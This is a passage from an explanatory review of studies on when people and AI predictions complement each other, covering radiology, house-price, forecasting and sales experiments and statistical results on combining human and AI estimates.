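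The researchers then formed 1,000 pairs of patients with identical values on all nine characteristics. Swapping the doctors' decisions within a pair changes the loss only if the doctors hospitalised one patient and discharged the other, and only one of the two had a bad outcome. This was true of 44 pairs. In 42 of them, the doctors had hospitalised the patient who had the bad outcome, whereas chance would have produced about 22 (p < 0.001).

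This is strong evidence that the doctors knew something the nine characteristics left out. For example, the score doesn't include whether a patient takes blood thinners, which can make bleeding worse, but a doctor can ask. The p-value doesn't measure how useful that knowledge was, though, and the result applies only to these nine inputs. If the hospital added medication to the algorithm's data, the doctors' advantage might shrink or disappear.

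The test also assumes that the expert's decision doesn't affect the outcome. Hospitalising a patient can affect it, but the problem was smaller here because a specialist usually made the later decision about urgent treatment, and the records showed whether discharged patients came back. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) adapts the test to decisions that are meant to change outcomes, checking whether college advisers' actions predict students' later results beyond what administrative data explain. Such a link is necessary but not sufficient to show that advisers target their help expertly.

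### Groups that algorithms cannot sort

Identical pairs are easy to find with nine simple inputs and almost impossible to find with X-rays. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, therefore look for groups of cases within which no algorithm from a chosen class can usefully separate one outcome from another. A group is indistinguishable if every algorithm f in the class satisfies

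|Cov(f(X), Y)| ≤ α

within the group, where α is a small tolerance. Covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together, so a value near zero means that the algorithm's predictions are almost unrelated to the outcomes.

The method divides all cases into such groups and, in each group, fits a line that predicts the outcome from the expert's judgment. Alur, Raghavan and Shah prove that this reduces the average squared error by at least 4 × Cov(Y, expert's prediction)² − 2α compared with any algorithm in the class. If the expert's judgments are unrelated to the outcomes in a group, the line is flat and they don't affect the prediction.

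They tried this on 500 chest X-rays, with eight leading algorithms and three radiologists looking for a collapsed lung. Overall, the radiologists and the algorithms did about equally well. But among the 148 patients for whom all eight algorithms predicted a collapse, the first radiologist correctly identified 84.0% of those with a collapsed lung and 42.9% of those without. The algorithms had identified every patient in this group who had a collapsed lung, but none of those who didn't.

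Those percentages correspond to 106 patients with a collapsed lung and 42 without, so the algorithms were wrong about 42 patients. The radiologist correctly cleared 18 of those 42 but missed 17 of the patients with a collapsed lung, and so was wrong about 41. Replacing the algorithms' answers with the radiologist's would result in only one fewer error, and would be harmful if missing a collapse is worse than a false alarm.

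Using the radiologist's answer as a signal is more promising. Without it, every patient in the group has a 72% chance of a collapsed lung. The chance rises to 79% if the radiologist reports a collapse and falls to 49% otherwise. The answer could therefore change a decision with a threshold between 49% and 79%. If treatment makes sense above 10%, as follow-up did in the earlier cancer example, the decision is the same whatever the radiologist reports.

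The radiologists in this study saw only the X-rays, with no contextual information, so their contribution must have come from reading the same images differently. Alur, Raghavan and Shah say their method doesn't show whether experts have extra information or use the same information better. The result also depends on the class of algorithms, since a ninth algorithm might separate patients whom the other eight could not.

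A second test used a much larger class, all decision trees up to five levels deep. The task was to judge from a photograph whether a group of people had solved an escape-room puzzle. Human judges saw the photograph itself, while the trees had only 33 features describing it. The best predictor built from such trees was right 72.2% of the time, and the best group of human judges 67.3%. Among photographs that the predictor scored alike, the judges' guesses still helped to predict who had succeeded. The judges were less accurate overall, but they had information beyond what trees of that size could extract from the 33 features.

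### Measuring complementarity after the fact

Andrea Ferrario and colleagues object in *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* that complementary performance is known only after the fact. Calculating it requires the correct answers, and a doctor who had those wouldn't need the AI's prediction. The doctor also can't tell from past success how long it will last once the AI is updated or the doctor learns from experience.

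One proposal is to treat past complementary performance as evidence of how reliable a process is. It starts from reliabilism, the view in philosophy that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually gets things right. A patient may then have good reason to accept a diagnosis from a doctor who uses an AI if that way of working has a good record, even before anyone can check the diagnosis.

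Ferrario and colleagues argue that complementary performance is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliability. If an AI never made a mistake, no team could outperform it, but a doctor who always followed it would be perfectly reliable. An untrained person and a poor AI could do better together than either does alone and still be wrong most of the time. Ferrario and colleagues would therefore also consider whether the AI predicts the right thing, whether anyone has validated its predictions under the conditions in which it is used, and whether the hospital trains its staff and monitors errors. They advise regulators not to make complementary performance a legal requirement.

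The objection is right about individual cases, but it would apply equally to an AI's accuracy, which people also calculate from past cases and use to guide later decisions. Past records can also support more specific advice than an overall average. A hospital can check whether all eight algorithms predict a collapsed lung before anyone knows the diagnosis, so it could decide in advance to consult a radiologist about exactly those patients. Ferrario and colleagues accept that the method of Alur and colleagues can guide design in advance, but point out that it still has to learn from past cases with known outcomes.

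Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, also argue that complementary performance is predictable. They sort cases into eight patterns, according to whether the person, the AI and the final decision were right. A team outperforms the AI exactly when it corrects more of the AI's wrong answers than it replaces right ones with errors. The same rule, applied to the person's answers, determines whether the team outperforms the person. In the example with 25 questions, the team corrected six of the AI's errors and introduced two. By tracking these corrections, a hospital would learn which part of the process to change.

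Such predictions hold only while errors follow roughly the same pattern. Alur and colleagues assume that future cases resemble past ones, and a new version of the AI could change which patients all the algorithms flag. People's behaviour may change too. In seven clinical case studies, Campagner and colleagues found that a strong AI advantage can discourage people from correcting the AI's remaining errors, which they call a "dominance trap".

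A hospital would therefore have to repeat its measurements after updates. Ferrario and colleagues note that this requires storing the person's prediction and the AI's prediction as well as the final decision. If doctors see the AI's answer before forming their own, the records won't contain an independent human judgment, so the hospital can't tell what the doctors would have added.

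## Experiments in which people see context the AI does not

Unlike most hospitals, experimenters can decide what the person and the AI each see, and can record the person's judgment before and after the AI's prediction appears. A few studies have given people case information that the AI did not have.

### House prices with and without photographs

Hemmer and colleagues asked people recruited online to estimate the prices of 15 houses. Their AI was a random forest, a model that averages the predictions of many decision trees. It used each house's street, city, floor area and numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms. All participants saw these facts, and a randomly chosen half also saw a photograph of the outside of each house. The AI did not receive the photographs, and the researchers told participants so.

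For each house, participants gave their own estimate, saw the AI's estimate with a range of likely prices, and then adjusted it into a final answer. The researchers recruited 120 people and analysed 101 after removing outliers and people who had entered prices above the stated maximum. The table shows the average errors, for houses with an average price of about $700,000 in the full data set:

| | Without photographs (53 people) | With photographs (48 people) |
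| --- | --- | --- |
| Person alone | $251,282 | $200,510 |
| AI alone | $163,080 | $163,080 |
| Person with AI | $160,095 | $148,009 |

Only people who saw photographs beat the AI by a statistically significant margin (p < 0.001). Without photographs, people's advantage over the AI was $2,985, which could easily be chance. The contextual information in the photographs led to complementary performance, even though people were much less accurate than the AI on their own.

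The photographs reduced the error of people working alone by about $50,800, but the error of people with the AI by only about $12,100. For these participants, the photographs and the AI's estimates behaved like substitutes, because each reduced error less when the other was available. For example, a photograph may show that a house is in an expensive area, but the AI could already infer that from the street and city.

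Hemmer and colleagues also calculated how much people used of the inherent complementarity potential, the improvement on the AI from always choosing the closer estimate:

| | Without photographs | With photographs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inherent potential | $42,995 | $61,970 |
| Part of it that people used | $14,468 (34%) | $27,860 (45%) |
| Net loss from making the AI's estimates worse | $11,483 | $12,789 |
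| Overall improvement on the AI | $2,985 | $15,071 |

People who saw photographs had more to contribute, and they used a larger share of it. Hemmer and colleagues conclude that the photographs made people better at combining their own estimates with the AI's. They had thought the photographs might instead make people worse at this, because people who know they have extra information might dismiss the AI.

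But the share could rise without any change in how people combine estimates. Suppose someone always takes the midpoint, and the AI's estimate is $100,000 too high while the person's is $40,000 too high. The midpoint is $70,000 too high, which captures half of the possible $60,000 improvement over the AI's estimate. If the person's estimate is $40,000 too low, the midpoint is only $30,000 too high, which is better than either estimate, so the whole $60,000 counts as used. Photographs could have raised the share just by making the person's and the AI's estimates fall on opposite sides of the true value more often.

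The experiment has other limits. Everyone valued the same 15 houses, and the significance test compared people's average errors with the AI's fixed error on those houses. So the result is good evidence that other people would beat this AI on these houses, but weaker evidence that they would do so on other houses. The "true" prices were asking prices, and the participants were not professional appraisers. Hemmer and colleagues also created the asymmetry themselves by leaving the photographs out of the AI's training data.

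A companion experiment suggests that people and AI can achieve complementary performance even when people have no extra context. Hemmer and colleagues asked 144 people to name the objects in distorted images, using the same images the AI had. People working with an ordinary image classifier made errors on 24.7% of images, compared with 26.7% for the classifier alone. With a classifier trained to do well on images that people find difficult, their error rate was 14.6%. The researchers chose the 15 test images so that both classifiers would have the same error rate but fail on different images. On the full test set, the specially trained classifier was less accurate, with an error rate of 33.8%, so the size of the improvement may not carry over to other images.

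### Radiologists with and without clinical histories

Agarwal and colleagues studied professionals using information they would normally have at work. Their experiment included 227 radiologists and 324 past patients from Stanford University's hospitals. The radiologists always saw the chest X-ray. Depending on the experimental condition, they also saw the clinical history, CheXpert's predictions, both or neither. The history consisted of the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results.

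Radiologists differ greatly in skill, and hiring them is expensive, so every participant worked under all four conditions. The researchers used three designs:

| Radiologists | Readings each | Arrangement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 159 | 60 | 15 different patients in each condition |
| 33 | 240 | The same 60 patients in every condition, in four sessions at least two weeks apart |
| 35 | 100 | The same 50 patients, first without the AI and then with it |

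Showing radiologists the same patients more than once showed how seeing the AI's prediction changed each radiologist's judgment of the same X-ray, but it also meant they might remember earlier predictions. In the design with sessions two weeks apart, their answers moved towards the AI's prediction when they could see it, but not when they had seen it only in an earlier session.

For each patient, the radiologists gave the probability of each condition and decided whether to recommend treatment or follow-up. Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers compared these answers with the average judgment of five experienced chest radiologists. If the experts judged a condition to be present and a participant gave it a probability of 80%, the participant's deviation was 0.20. The main analysis covered two broad categories, airspace opacity (such as the pale patch in the opening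 example) and abnormalities of the heart and the middle of the chest.

The clinical history reduced the average deviation, which was about 0.22, by 4.0% (p < 0.05), or roughly 0.01. This supports the relevance premise, but the effect was small.

The AI's predictions produced no significant improvement on average, with or without the history, even though the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. An ideal combination of its predictions with theirs would have been more accurate than 86% of the radiologists. The radiologists did take the predictions into account, since seeing them reduced the gap between their probabilities and the AI's by 18.3%. They also took about 4% longer when they saw the predictions.

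In the average, improvements and losses offset each other. Seeing the AI's prediction made radiologists more accurate when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, but less accurate when its probability was in the middle of the range. The predictions also helped radiologists who had been uncertain, but made those who had been confident that the condition was absent less accurate. An ideal decision-maker would never do worse on average after receiving extra information, so at least some radiologists were using the predictions incorrectly.

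Comparing participants' answers with expert opinion may overstate the benefit of the history, because the five experts had also read it but had not seen the AI's predictions. If the history misled experts and participants in the same direction, the participants' answers would count as more accurate. However, the main results held under several other standards, including one based on the other participants' answers. Lack of effort is unlikely to explain the results, since participants were about as accurate as the Stanford radiologists who had originally read the X-rays.

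### Two errors in using the predictions

To explain the losses, Agarwal and colleagues fitted an equation for how radiologists changed their minds:

log(odds with the AI) = b × log(likelihood ratio of the AI's prediction) + d × log(odds without the AI)

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the AI's prediction is if the patient has the condition than if not. The equation is Bayes' rule when b and d are both 1 and the likelihood ratio accounts for what the radiologist already knows. The estimates were 0.26 for b and 0.87 for d, from an equation that also included a constant. The radiologists gave roughly the right weight to their own judgment (d) and far too little to the AI's prediction (b). A prediction that should have multiplied the odds by 10 multiplied them by only about 1.8 (10^0.26).

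Agarwal and colleagues call this underweighting of the AI's prediction automation neglect. It can't explain the losses by itself, because a radiologist who moves too little in the right direction still improves. The radiologists also treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own judgment, although both came from the same X-ray. Agarwal and colleagues call this second error signal dependence neglect, which extends correlation neglect to more general kinds of dependence.

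Radiologists who treat the AI's prediction as separate evidence can move in the wrong direction. Suppose 10% of patients have a condition, a radiologist puts the probability at 60% after noticing a shadow, and the AI gives 30%. Since 30% is well above the 10% average, the radiologist will raise the estimate above 60%. But if the AI had already taken into account the shadow and everything else the radiologist noticed, the right answer would be 30%.

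The researchers estimated how often this happened. They sorted readings by what would follow if the radiologist gave the AI's prediction full weight as independent evidence, and then measured what the AI actually did to accuracy in each group:

| Expected change of mind | Share of readings | Change in deviation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right direction, not too far | 24.7% | −0.111 |
| Right direction, too far | 53.8% | +0.033 |
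| Wrong direction | 21.5% | +0.043 |

A negative number is an improvement. The large improvement in a quarter of the readings and the smaller losses in the rest cancel almost exactly when weighted by their shares of the readings, which fits the absence of an average effect.

The evidence is less direct for the two errors than for the effects of the history and the AI. The researchers could not observe what a radiologist noticed in an X-ray, so they inferred it from the probabilities the same radiologist had given without the AI. They registered the main comparisons before the experiment, but not the model. However, the version of the model with correlation neglect fitted much better than the versions without it, and only that version reproduced the losses when the AI was uncertain.

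The house-price participants and the radiologists both had everything the AI had plus some context, but seeing the AI's answer helped only the first group. One likely reason is that the house-price participants were so much less accurate than the AI that almost any movement towards its estimate would help them. They also started from the AI's estimate when giving a final answer. No experiment has varied these features together, so it is hard to say which mattered most.

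### Giving each case to the radiologist or the AI

If radiologists combine information badly, a hospital might do better by not asking them to combine it. Agarwal and colleagues calculated the best way to use the AI's prediction to assign each case to the AI alone, a radiologist alone or a radiologist who sees the prediction. They valued a radiologist's time at $10 per patient, and estimated from the participants' recommendations that a false alarm is half as bad as a missed diagnosis.

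For airspace opacity, the best division of cases between radiologists and the AI depends on the cost of a missed diagnosis. If a missed diagnosis costs less than about $100, the AI should decide almost every case, because a radiologist's time costs more than the errors it would prevent. When a missed diagnosis is costly enough, radiologists should take part in about half of the cases, and in most of those they should not see the AI's prediction. The most accurate division would reduce errors and save $5 per patient compared with having radiologists read every case unaided.

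The result would be very different for people who combined information correctly. Above $100, the share of cases assigned to a person with the AI would rise sharply, although even at $10,000 the AI would decide 21% of cases alone because a person would not change the decision. The case for separating radiologists from the AI therefore depends on their errors in combining information and could disappear if training corrected those errors. The calculation also considers one condition at a time and assumes that radiologists would behave the same once they knew they were receiving only selected cases.

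Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found a partly different result in a later experiment on fact-checking. The best policy there, too, let the AI decide when it was confident and gave people the uncertain cases. But it also showed those people the AI's prediction, although this added a negligible benefit beyond dividing the cases. People gave the AI too little weight mainly because they overestimated the accuracy of their own information, and less because they distrusted the AI.

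Other experiments also offer some support for dividing the work. In their 2026 analysis of studies using generative AI, Vaccaro and colleagues compared the joint results of a person and an AI with those of whichever did better alone. Joint results were better relative to this baseline when the two handled different parts of a task (p = 0.031). The experiments compared also differed in other ways, so the division of labour may not have caused the better results.

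### Different views of the same jar

In the house-price and radiology experiments, people saw everything the AI saw. In *Combining Human and AI Strengths in Object Counting under Information Asymmetry* (Liu and Steyvers, 2024), a person and an AI each estimated the number of objects in a jar from an angle the other did not see. A statistical model then combined their estimates according to the quality of each view. The combined estimate was more accurate than either estimate alone, and more accurate than those from methods that ignored the difference between the views.

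*Seeing Things Differently*, by Kumar, Tham and Steyvers, used a similar task to see how well people combine the estimates themselves, which they did not do in the study above. The jars contained cylinders, disks or spheres. Cylinders are easier to count from above, and disks are easier to count from the side. In a preliminary experiment, 200 people chose between pairs of views, and they preferred the views that led to smaller errors.

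In the main experiment, 275 people estimated the number of objects, then saw an adviser's estimate and a picture of an empty jar from the adviser's angle. They could then revise their answer. The researchers told 200 of them that the adviser was human and 75 that it was an AI, but all the advice came from people in an earlier experiment.

Participants moved further towards the advice when the adviser had the better view, so they took the difference in information into account, but they still moved too little. On average, they moved 46% to 49% of the way towards an estimate labelled as an AI's, depending on the shape, and 38% or 39% of the way towards one labelled as a person's. Advice labelled as an AI's still reduced the average error, measured on a logarithmic scale, from 0.12 to 0.09 for cylinders and from 0.15 to 0.10 for disks, but only from 0.38 to 0.36 for spheres, which were the hardest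 to count.

The standard for "too little" is rough because Kumar and colleagues calculated the best weight for each jar from the true number of objects, which no participant knew. The study also can't show how people respond to the kinds of mistakes a real AI makes. It shows that people can adjust for the quality of an adviser's information when that quality is easy to see. An empty jar makes the quality of a view obvious, but a radiologist has no comparable picture of what CheXpert detects in an X-ray.

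### Managers who adjust sales forecasts

Companies were combining statistical predictions with people's extra knowledge long before these experiments. For example, a program forecasts sales from past sales, and a manager who knows about a planned promotion or a lost customer then adjusts the forecast. Hemmer and colleagues cite Sanders and Ritzman, who found in 1995 that combining statistical forecasts with those of people who had contextual information could improve accuracy.

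In *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (2009), Robert Fildes and colleagues examined more than 60,000 forecasts from four supply-chain companies. Managers' adjustments improved accuracy on average in three of the four companies. Large adjustments tended to help more, while small ones often made forecasts worse. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones and were more often in the wrong direction, which suggests that managers were too optimistic.

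A plausible explanation is that managers made large changes when they had specific information and small ones when they only felt that a forecast looked wrong. The companies' records don't show what each manager knew, so they can't confirm or refute this. But the managers were making real decisions with their own sources of information, so the study is a useful check on experiments in which researchers choose the context and give it to participants.

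### Why the average result is worse

These results look more favourable than the average in the 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which people with AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. That shortfall is unlikely to be chance (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The meta-analysis gives no count of the experiments in which people had information that the AI lacked.

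Probably few experiments in the meta-analysis gave people context that the AI lacked. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined all 74 papers and found that all 370 results came from laboratory or online experiments. Participants in such experiments know little about a case beyond what the researchers show them, so they have extra context only if the researchers withhold something from the AI, as Hemmer and colleagues did with the photographs. In common tasks such as classifying a product review, the person and the AI usually have the same text.

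The meta-analysis is therefore weak evidence against the value of different information, because it mostly measures what happens when people and AI process similar information differently. Vaccaro and colleagues also found that combinations did better than either party alone when people were more accurate than the AI, and worse than the AI when the AI was more accurate. The house-price experiment departs from this pattern, since people with photographs improved on the AI even though its average error was about $37,000 smaller than theirs. One would expect this if the less accurate party has information of its own, but a single experiment with 15 houses can't establish a general exception.

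Berger and colleagues instead think the average was poor because participants rarely had a chance to learn. A typical experiment had one session, about 30 cases and no practice. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions in which participants found out the correct answers as they went along, and only three of those examined how people's use of the AI changed over time.

They compared the results with and without this feedback, again measuring the combination against the better of the person and the AI alone:

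| | Number of results | Average difference | 95% credible interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Feedback | 98 | +0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| AI explanations, no feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| AI explanations and feedback | 24 | +0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

The estimates are positive with feedback and negative without it, but both intervals for feedback include zero. The contrast is clearer in experiments where the AI explained its predictions. Berger and colleagues suggest that explanations help mainly when people can check them against the correct answers and so learn when the AI is reliable. None of the studies randomly assigned feedback, so other differences between the experiments may explain the contrast. Berger and colleagues call their evidence tentative and recommend experiments that vary feedback directly.

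The same doubt applies to several of the experiments with contextual information. The house-price participants learned the true price of only two practice houses, and Kumar and colleagues gave no feedback. Agarwal and colleagues showed radiologists 50 examples of the AI's output before they began, but left the effects of longer training and experience to future research. With enough feedback, people might learn to give the AI more weight, or notice that it tends to repeat what they have already seen.

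How much people could learn from feedback would depend on the work. Berger and colleagues point out that feedback helps much less when it is noisy or delayed. A sales manager sees the actual figures within weeks, but a radiologist may never find out whether a reading was right. Many chest conditions have no definitive test, and doctors usually investigate further only when the first reading suggests a problem.

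## Combining two predictions when their reliability is unknown

The radiologists in the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues gave CheXpert's predictions the wrong weight, a mistake that training might correct. But nobody can choose the right weight without knowing how accurate the AI is on the task. A scientist who asks a language model about a new kind of experiment has no record of how well it predicts such experiments. So the compatibility premise can fail even for someone who reasons perfectly.

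Byun and Wilder (2026) analyse this situation in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*. They find that the outcome depends heavily on error correlation, the extent to which the person and the AI err in the same direction on the same cases.

### A trusted estimate and an untested one

Suppose the scientist predicts the effects of many planned experiments and asks a language model to do the same. In Byun and Wilder's model, the state Y is the true effect of an experiment, and each prediction combines a response to the truth with a random error:

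H = λ(H) × Y + error(H)

A = λ(A) × Y + error(A)

H is the scientist's signal and A is the AI's. The numbers λ(H) and λ(A) measure how strongly each signal responds to the truth, Y. All the quantities have normal distributions centred on zero, and the two errors may be correlated. The loss is squared error. Byun and Wilder rescale H so that it is the scientist's best estimate of Y without the AI.

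The scientist knows from experience how H relates to Y, and can easily compare H with A by asking the model for hundreds of predictions. Learning how A relates to Y is hard because it requires running the experiments. Byun and Wilder therefore give the scientist an uncertainty set, a list of possibilities that agree on everything except Cov(A, Y), the covariance between the AI's signal and the truth.

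The scientist wants a rule that uses A and has a lower expected loss than H alone, whichever possibility is true. Such a rule would guarantee augmentation but not complementary performance.

### What the AI adds to the person's estimate

The safe rule starts by removing from A whatever the scientist could have predicted from H. What remains is the residual:

R = A − [Cov(H, A) / Var(H)] × H

The scientist then adds a small multiple of the residual to the original estimate, giving H + bR. This helps if R tends to be high when Y is high. Byun and Wilder's equations imply that

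Cov(R, Y) = Cov(A, Y) × (noise share of H) − error covariance

where the noise share is the fraction of the variance of H that comes from error. If the AI's signal rises with the truth and the scientist's signal contains any noise, the first term is positive. If the errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated, subtracting their covariance can't reduce the total. So R must rise with Y, and a small enough positive b is certain to lower the expected loss. The scientist needs only a minimum value for Cov(A, Y) to choose b.

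For example, suppose the true effects have a variance of 1 and the scientist's estimates have a variance of 0.5, half of which is noise. The scientist's expected squared error is then 0.5. The AI's predictions have a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.1 with the scientist's, and the scientist is confident that their covariance with the truth is at least 0.2. The residual is A − 0.2H, and the safest b is about 0.1. If the scientist predicts an effect of 1 and the AI predicts 0.9, the residual is 0.7 and the final estimate is 1.07. The final estimate is higher than the scientist's even though the AI's prediction is lower, because the two sets of predictions are only weakly related. When the scientist predicts 1, the AI predicts 0.2 on average, so 0.9 is higher than expected.

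This rule reduces the expected loss from 0.50 to 0.49 if Cov(A, Y) is 0.2, and to 0.45 if it is 0.4. A scientist who knew that the covariance was 0.4 would choose a larger b and reduce the loss to 0.41, so the guarantee adds 0.04 to the expected loss in that case.

Positively correlated errors don't always rule out a guarantee. Byun and Wilder prove that a rule with a positive weight on the AI is certain to help exactly when

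largest error covariance < smallest Cov(A, Y) × (noise share of H)

In the example, the right-hand side is 0.2 × 1/2 = 0.1, which with these variances corresponds to an error correlation of only about 0.2. For a better scientist, whose signal was one fifth noise, the limit would fall to 0.04. Byun and Wilder interpret this as a shift from complementarity towards automation, because when errors are correlated, the case for using the AI depends on the AI predicting well and the person predicting poorly.

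### Two explanations for agreement

When the scientist's and the AI's predictions agree, they may both be following the truth or both making the same mistake. The scientist can measure the agreement but not how much of it comes from each source. Because Byun and Wilder hold Cov(H, A) fixed, their condition reduces to a simpler one:

smallest Cov(A, Y) > Cov(H, A)

The errors in the scientist's prediction H and the AI's prediction A are uncorrelated or negatively correlated only if A covaries more with the truth Y than with H. The scientist therefore can't check for uncorrelated errors just by comparing the two predictions. In the example, Cov(H, A) is 0.1, and Cov(A, Y) must be at least 0.2 to meet the condition. Assuming that the condition holds means assuming that the AI is accurate enough to explain its agreement with the scientist.

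Now suppose the predictions agree more, with a covariance of 0.3, and Cov(A, Y) could be either 0.2 or 0.4. If the scientist knew which, the AI would help in both cases:

| Cov(A, Y) | Best weight on the residual | Expected loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 | +0.12 | 0.488 |
| 0.2 | −0.12 | 0.488 |

In the second case, the negative weight is right because a high residual is a sign that a shared error has pushed both predictions up. Byun and Wilder prove that when the distribution is known, the AI helps whenever its residual has any correlation with the truth, positive or negative. The marginal value of the AI's signal is 0.012 in both rows. But a scientist who doesn't know which row applies can't be sure of gaining anything, because the two rows need weights of opposite sign and the wrong sign does harm.

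A guarantee is a demanding standard, though. If the scientist thought there was a 75% chance that Cov(A, Y) was 0.4, its expected value would be 0.35, and a small positive weight would lower the expected loss. Byun and Wilder note that a person who can assign probabilities to the AI's possible levels of quality can average over them. The problem is hardest for people who have no good basis for such probabilities.

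### Deciding whether to invest

Byun and Wilder extend the result to yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to pursue a project that pays off only if its effect exceeds a threshold. The person should invest if the probability of success is higher than the ratio of cost to payoff. The safe rule is to calculate a range for that probability, then invest if even the lowest value is above the ratio, decline if even the highest value is below it, and otherwise follow the person's original decision.

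The range is necessary because information that raises the expected effect can still lower the estimated chance of success. Suppose a scientist expects an effect of 0, with a standard deviation of 0.7, and the project needs an effect above 1. The chance of success is 7.7%. If the AI's prediction raises the expected effect to 0.05 but reduces the standard deviation to 0.6, the chance falls to 5.7%, because the smaller standard deviation makes very large effects less likely.

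The condition on error covariance is the same as before. For squared error, Byun and Wilder also drop the assumption of normal distributions. They require only that the AI's signal always rises with the truth at or above some minimum rate, and that its average error doesn't rise with the person's error.

### Error correlations in real forecasts

To see whether people and language models meet these conditions, Byun and Wilder compared their predictions on two sets of data. The first was ForecastBench, a collection of questions about future events (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024). Byun and Wilder used 7,383 forecasts by expert forecasters on 181 questions and asked GPT-5 for its own. The second set covered 43 survey experiments from TESS, a US social science programme. For these, they compared people's predictions of the size of each effect with GPT-5-mini's.

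The errors were positively correlated in both, at 0.963 for ForecastBench and 0.216 for TESS. Byun and Wilder then tried to lower the correlations by changing the instructions to the model. The table gives the results for the main prompts, with the average squared error after their safe rule combined the two predictions:

| Instruction to the model | ForecastBench: error correlation | ForecastBench: combined error | TESS: error correlation | TESS: combined error |
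| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary forecast | 0.963 | 0.154 | 0.216 | 0.00510 |
| Predict people's error and correct for it | 0.995 | 0.154 | 0.175 | 0.00520 |
| Reason differently from its own first answer | 0.966 | 0.154 | 0.213 | 0.00519 |
| Reason differently from a person's explanation | 0.985 | 0.154 | not tested | not tested |
| Ignore background information | 0.967 | 0.154 | not tested | not tested |
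| Predict the opposite of typical forecasters | 0.498 | 0.153 | −0.338 | 0.00490 |

After statistical correction, the human forecasts alone had errors of 0.154 on ForecastBench and 0.00524 on TESS. Adding the AI's predictions barely reduced the error on ForecastBench. On TESS, it reduced the error by 2.7% with the ordinary prompt and 6.5% with the contrarian one.

Only the contrarian prompt, which explicitly asked for an "unreasonable prediction", had a large effect on the correlation. On TESS, it made the model less accurate by itself (its error rose from 0.0285 to 0.0351) but more useful in combination. Byun and Wilder write in their introduction that prompts such as telling the model to focus on factors others may have missed meaningfully reduce the correlation, but the prompts closest to that description, which asked for different reasoning, hardly changed it. Telling the model to ignore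 background information didn't help either, so giving an AI less information than people have doesn't necessarily give it different errors.

The ForecastBench figures need caution. The human forecasts had an average squared error of 0.514 before correction, while saying 50% every time would give 0.25, as Karger and colleagues point out. *Foresight Arena* (2026) lists published scores of 0.121 for the general public and 0.096 for expert forecasters on the same benchmark. GPT-5's error also fell from 0.451 to 0.216 when Byun and Wilder asked it to be unreasonable, which would be strange if its ordinary forecasts had been sensible. Byun and Wilder don't explain the poor scores, which might come from how questions were chosen or how they matched forecasts to outcomes.

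Forecasters who share no information can also have highly correlated errors when they predict yes-or-no events. Suppose half of all events happen, and two forecasters give probabilities that vary at random around 50%, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If an error is the difference between the forecast and the outcome, most of the variation in each forecaster's errors comes from the outcome, which is the same for both. Their errors therefore have a correlation of 0.96, even though their forecasts are independent. Byun and Wilder's model uses the errors that remain after accounting for the truth, and for these two forecasters those errors are uncorrelated. The TESS figure is more informative because effect sizes are continuous.

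Other forecasting data are more encouraging. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) tested an AI system on 1,610 questions from prediction markets, where people bet on events and the prices reflect their combined judgment. The system was slightly less accurate than the market, but combining the two gave better forecasts than the market alone. The AI therefore had information that the prices did not reflect. This is evidence that the AI's forecasts had positive marginal value on questions with known outcomes, but it does not guarantee the same for questions whose outcomes are still unknown.

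### Two calibrated predictions that mislead together

Perhaps a person could avoid the problem by using only an AI whose probabilities are calibrated. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, prove that this is not enough. They make four assumptions:

- The state is a yes-or-no fact.
- The person and the AI each give a calibrated probability.
- A fixed rule turns each pair of probabilities into a yes or a no.
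- The loss is the share of wrong answers.

Peng and colleagues call a rule for combining two predictions reliable if, in every possible situation, it is at least as accurate as the less accurate party. This is a much weaker requirement than complementary performance. Even so, they prove that every reliable rule always follows the same party, except possibly when the other is completely certain. So neither averaging the probabilities nor following the more confident party is reliable.

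An example built by the method in their proof shows how averaging fails. A person and an AI assess 32 patients, six of whom are ill:

| Patients | Person's probability | AI's probability | Average | Truth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 75% | 20% | 47.5% | Ill |
| 3 | 20% | 75% | 47.5% | Ill |
| 1 | 75% | 0% | 37.5% | Healthy |
| 1 | 0% | 75% | 37.5% | Healthy |
| 12 | 0% | 20% | 10% | Healthy |
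| 12 | 20% | 0% | 10% | Healthy |

The person and the AI are both calibrated. Each gives four patients a 75% probability of being ill, and three of them are. Each gives 15 patients a 20% probability, and three of them are ill. Each gives the other 13 patients a 0% probability, and none of them are ill.

If either party decided alone and answered yes above 50%, it would make four errors, with one false alarm and three missed cases. The average of the two predictions is below 50% for every patient, so averaging misses all six ill people. Following the more confident party also misses all six, because 20% is further from 50% than 75% is.

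Yet the two predictions together are enough for a perfect diagnosis, because patients are ill exactly when one party says 75% and the other says 20%. Anyone with past records of both predictions and the outcomes could learn this rule. Knowing that each party is calibrated isn't enough to find it, because calibration describes each party's predictions separately. Of all the patients to whom the AI gives a 20% chance of illness, 20% are ill, but in this example every one of them to whom the person gives 75% is ill.

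Certainty is an exception because no further information can change it. If a calibrated AI predicts a 0% chance of disease, every patient with that prediction is healthy, whatever the person thinks. Following the person except when the AI is certain would remove the person's one false alarm, reducing the errors from four to three. Peng and colleagues suggest this as a safe way to collaborate, with one party making the decisions and the other overriding only obvious mistakes. A 95% prediction would not be enough to justify an override, since the patients on whom the two disagree might be mostly the other 5%.

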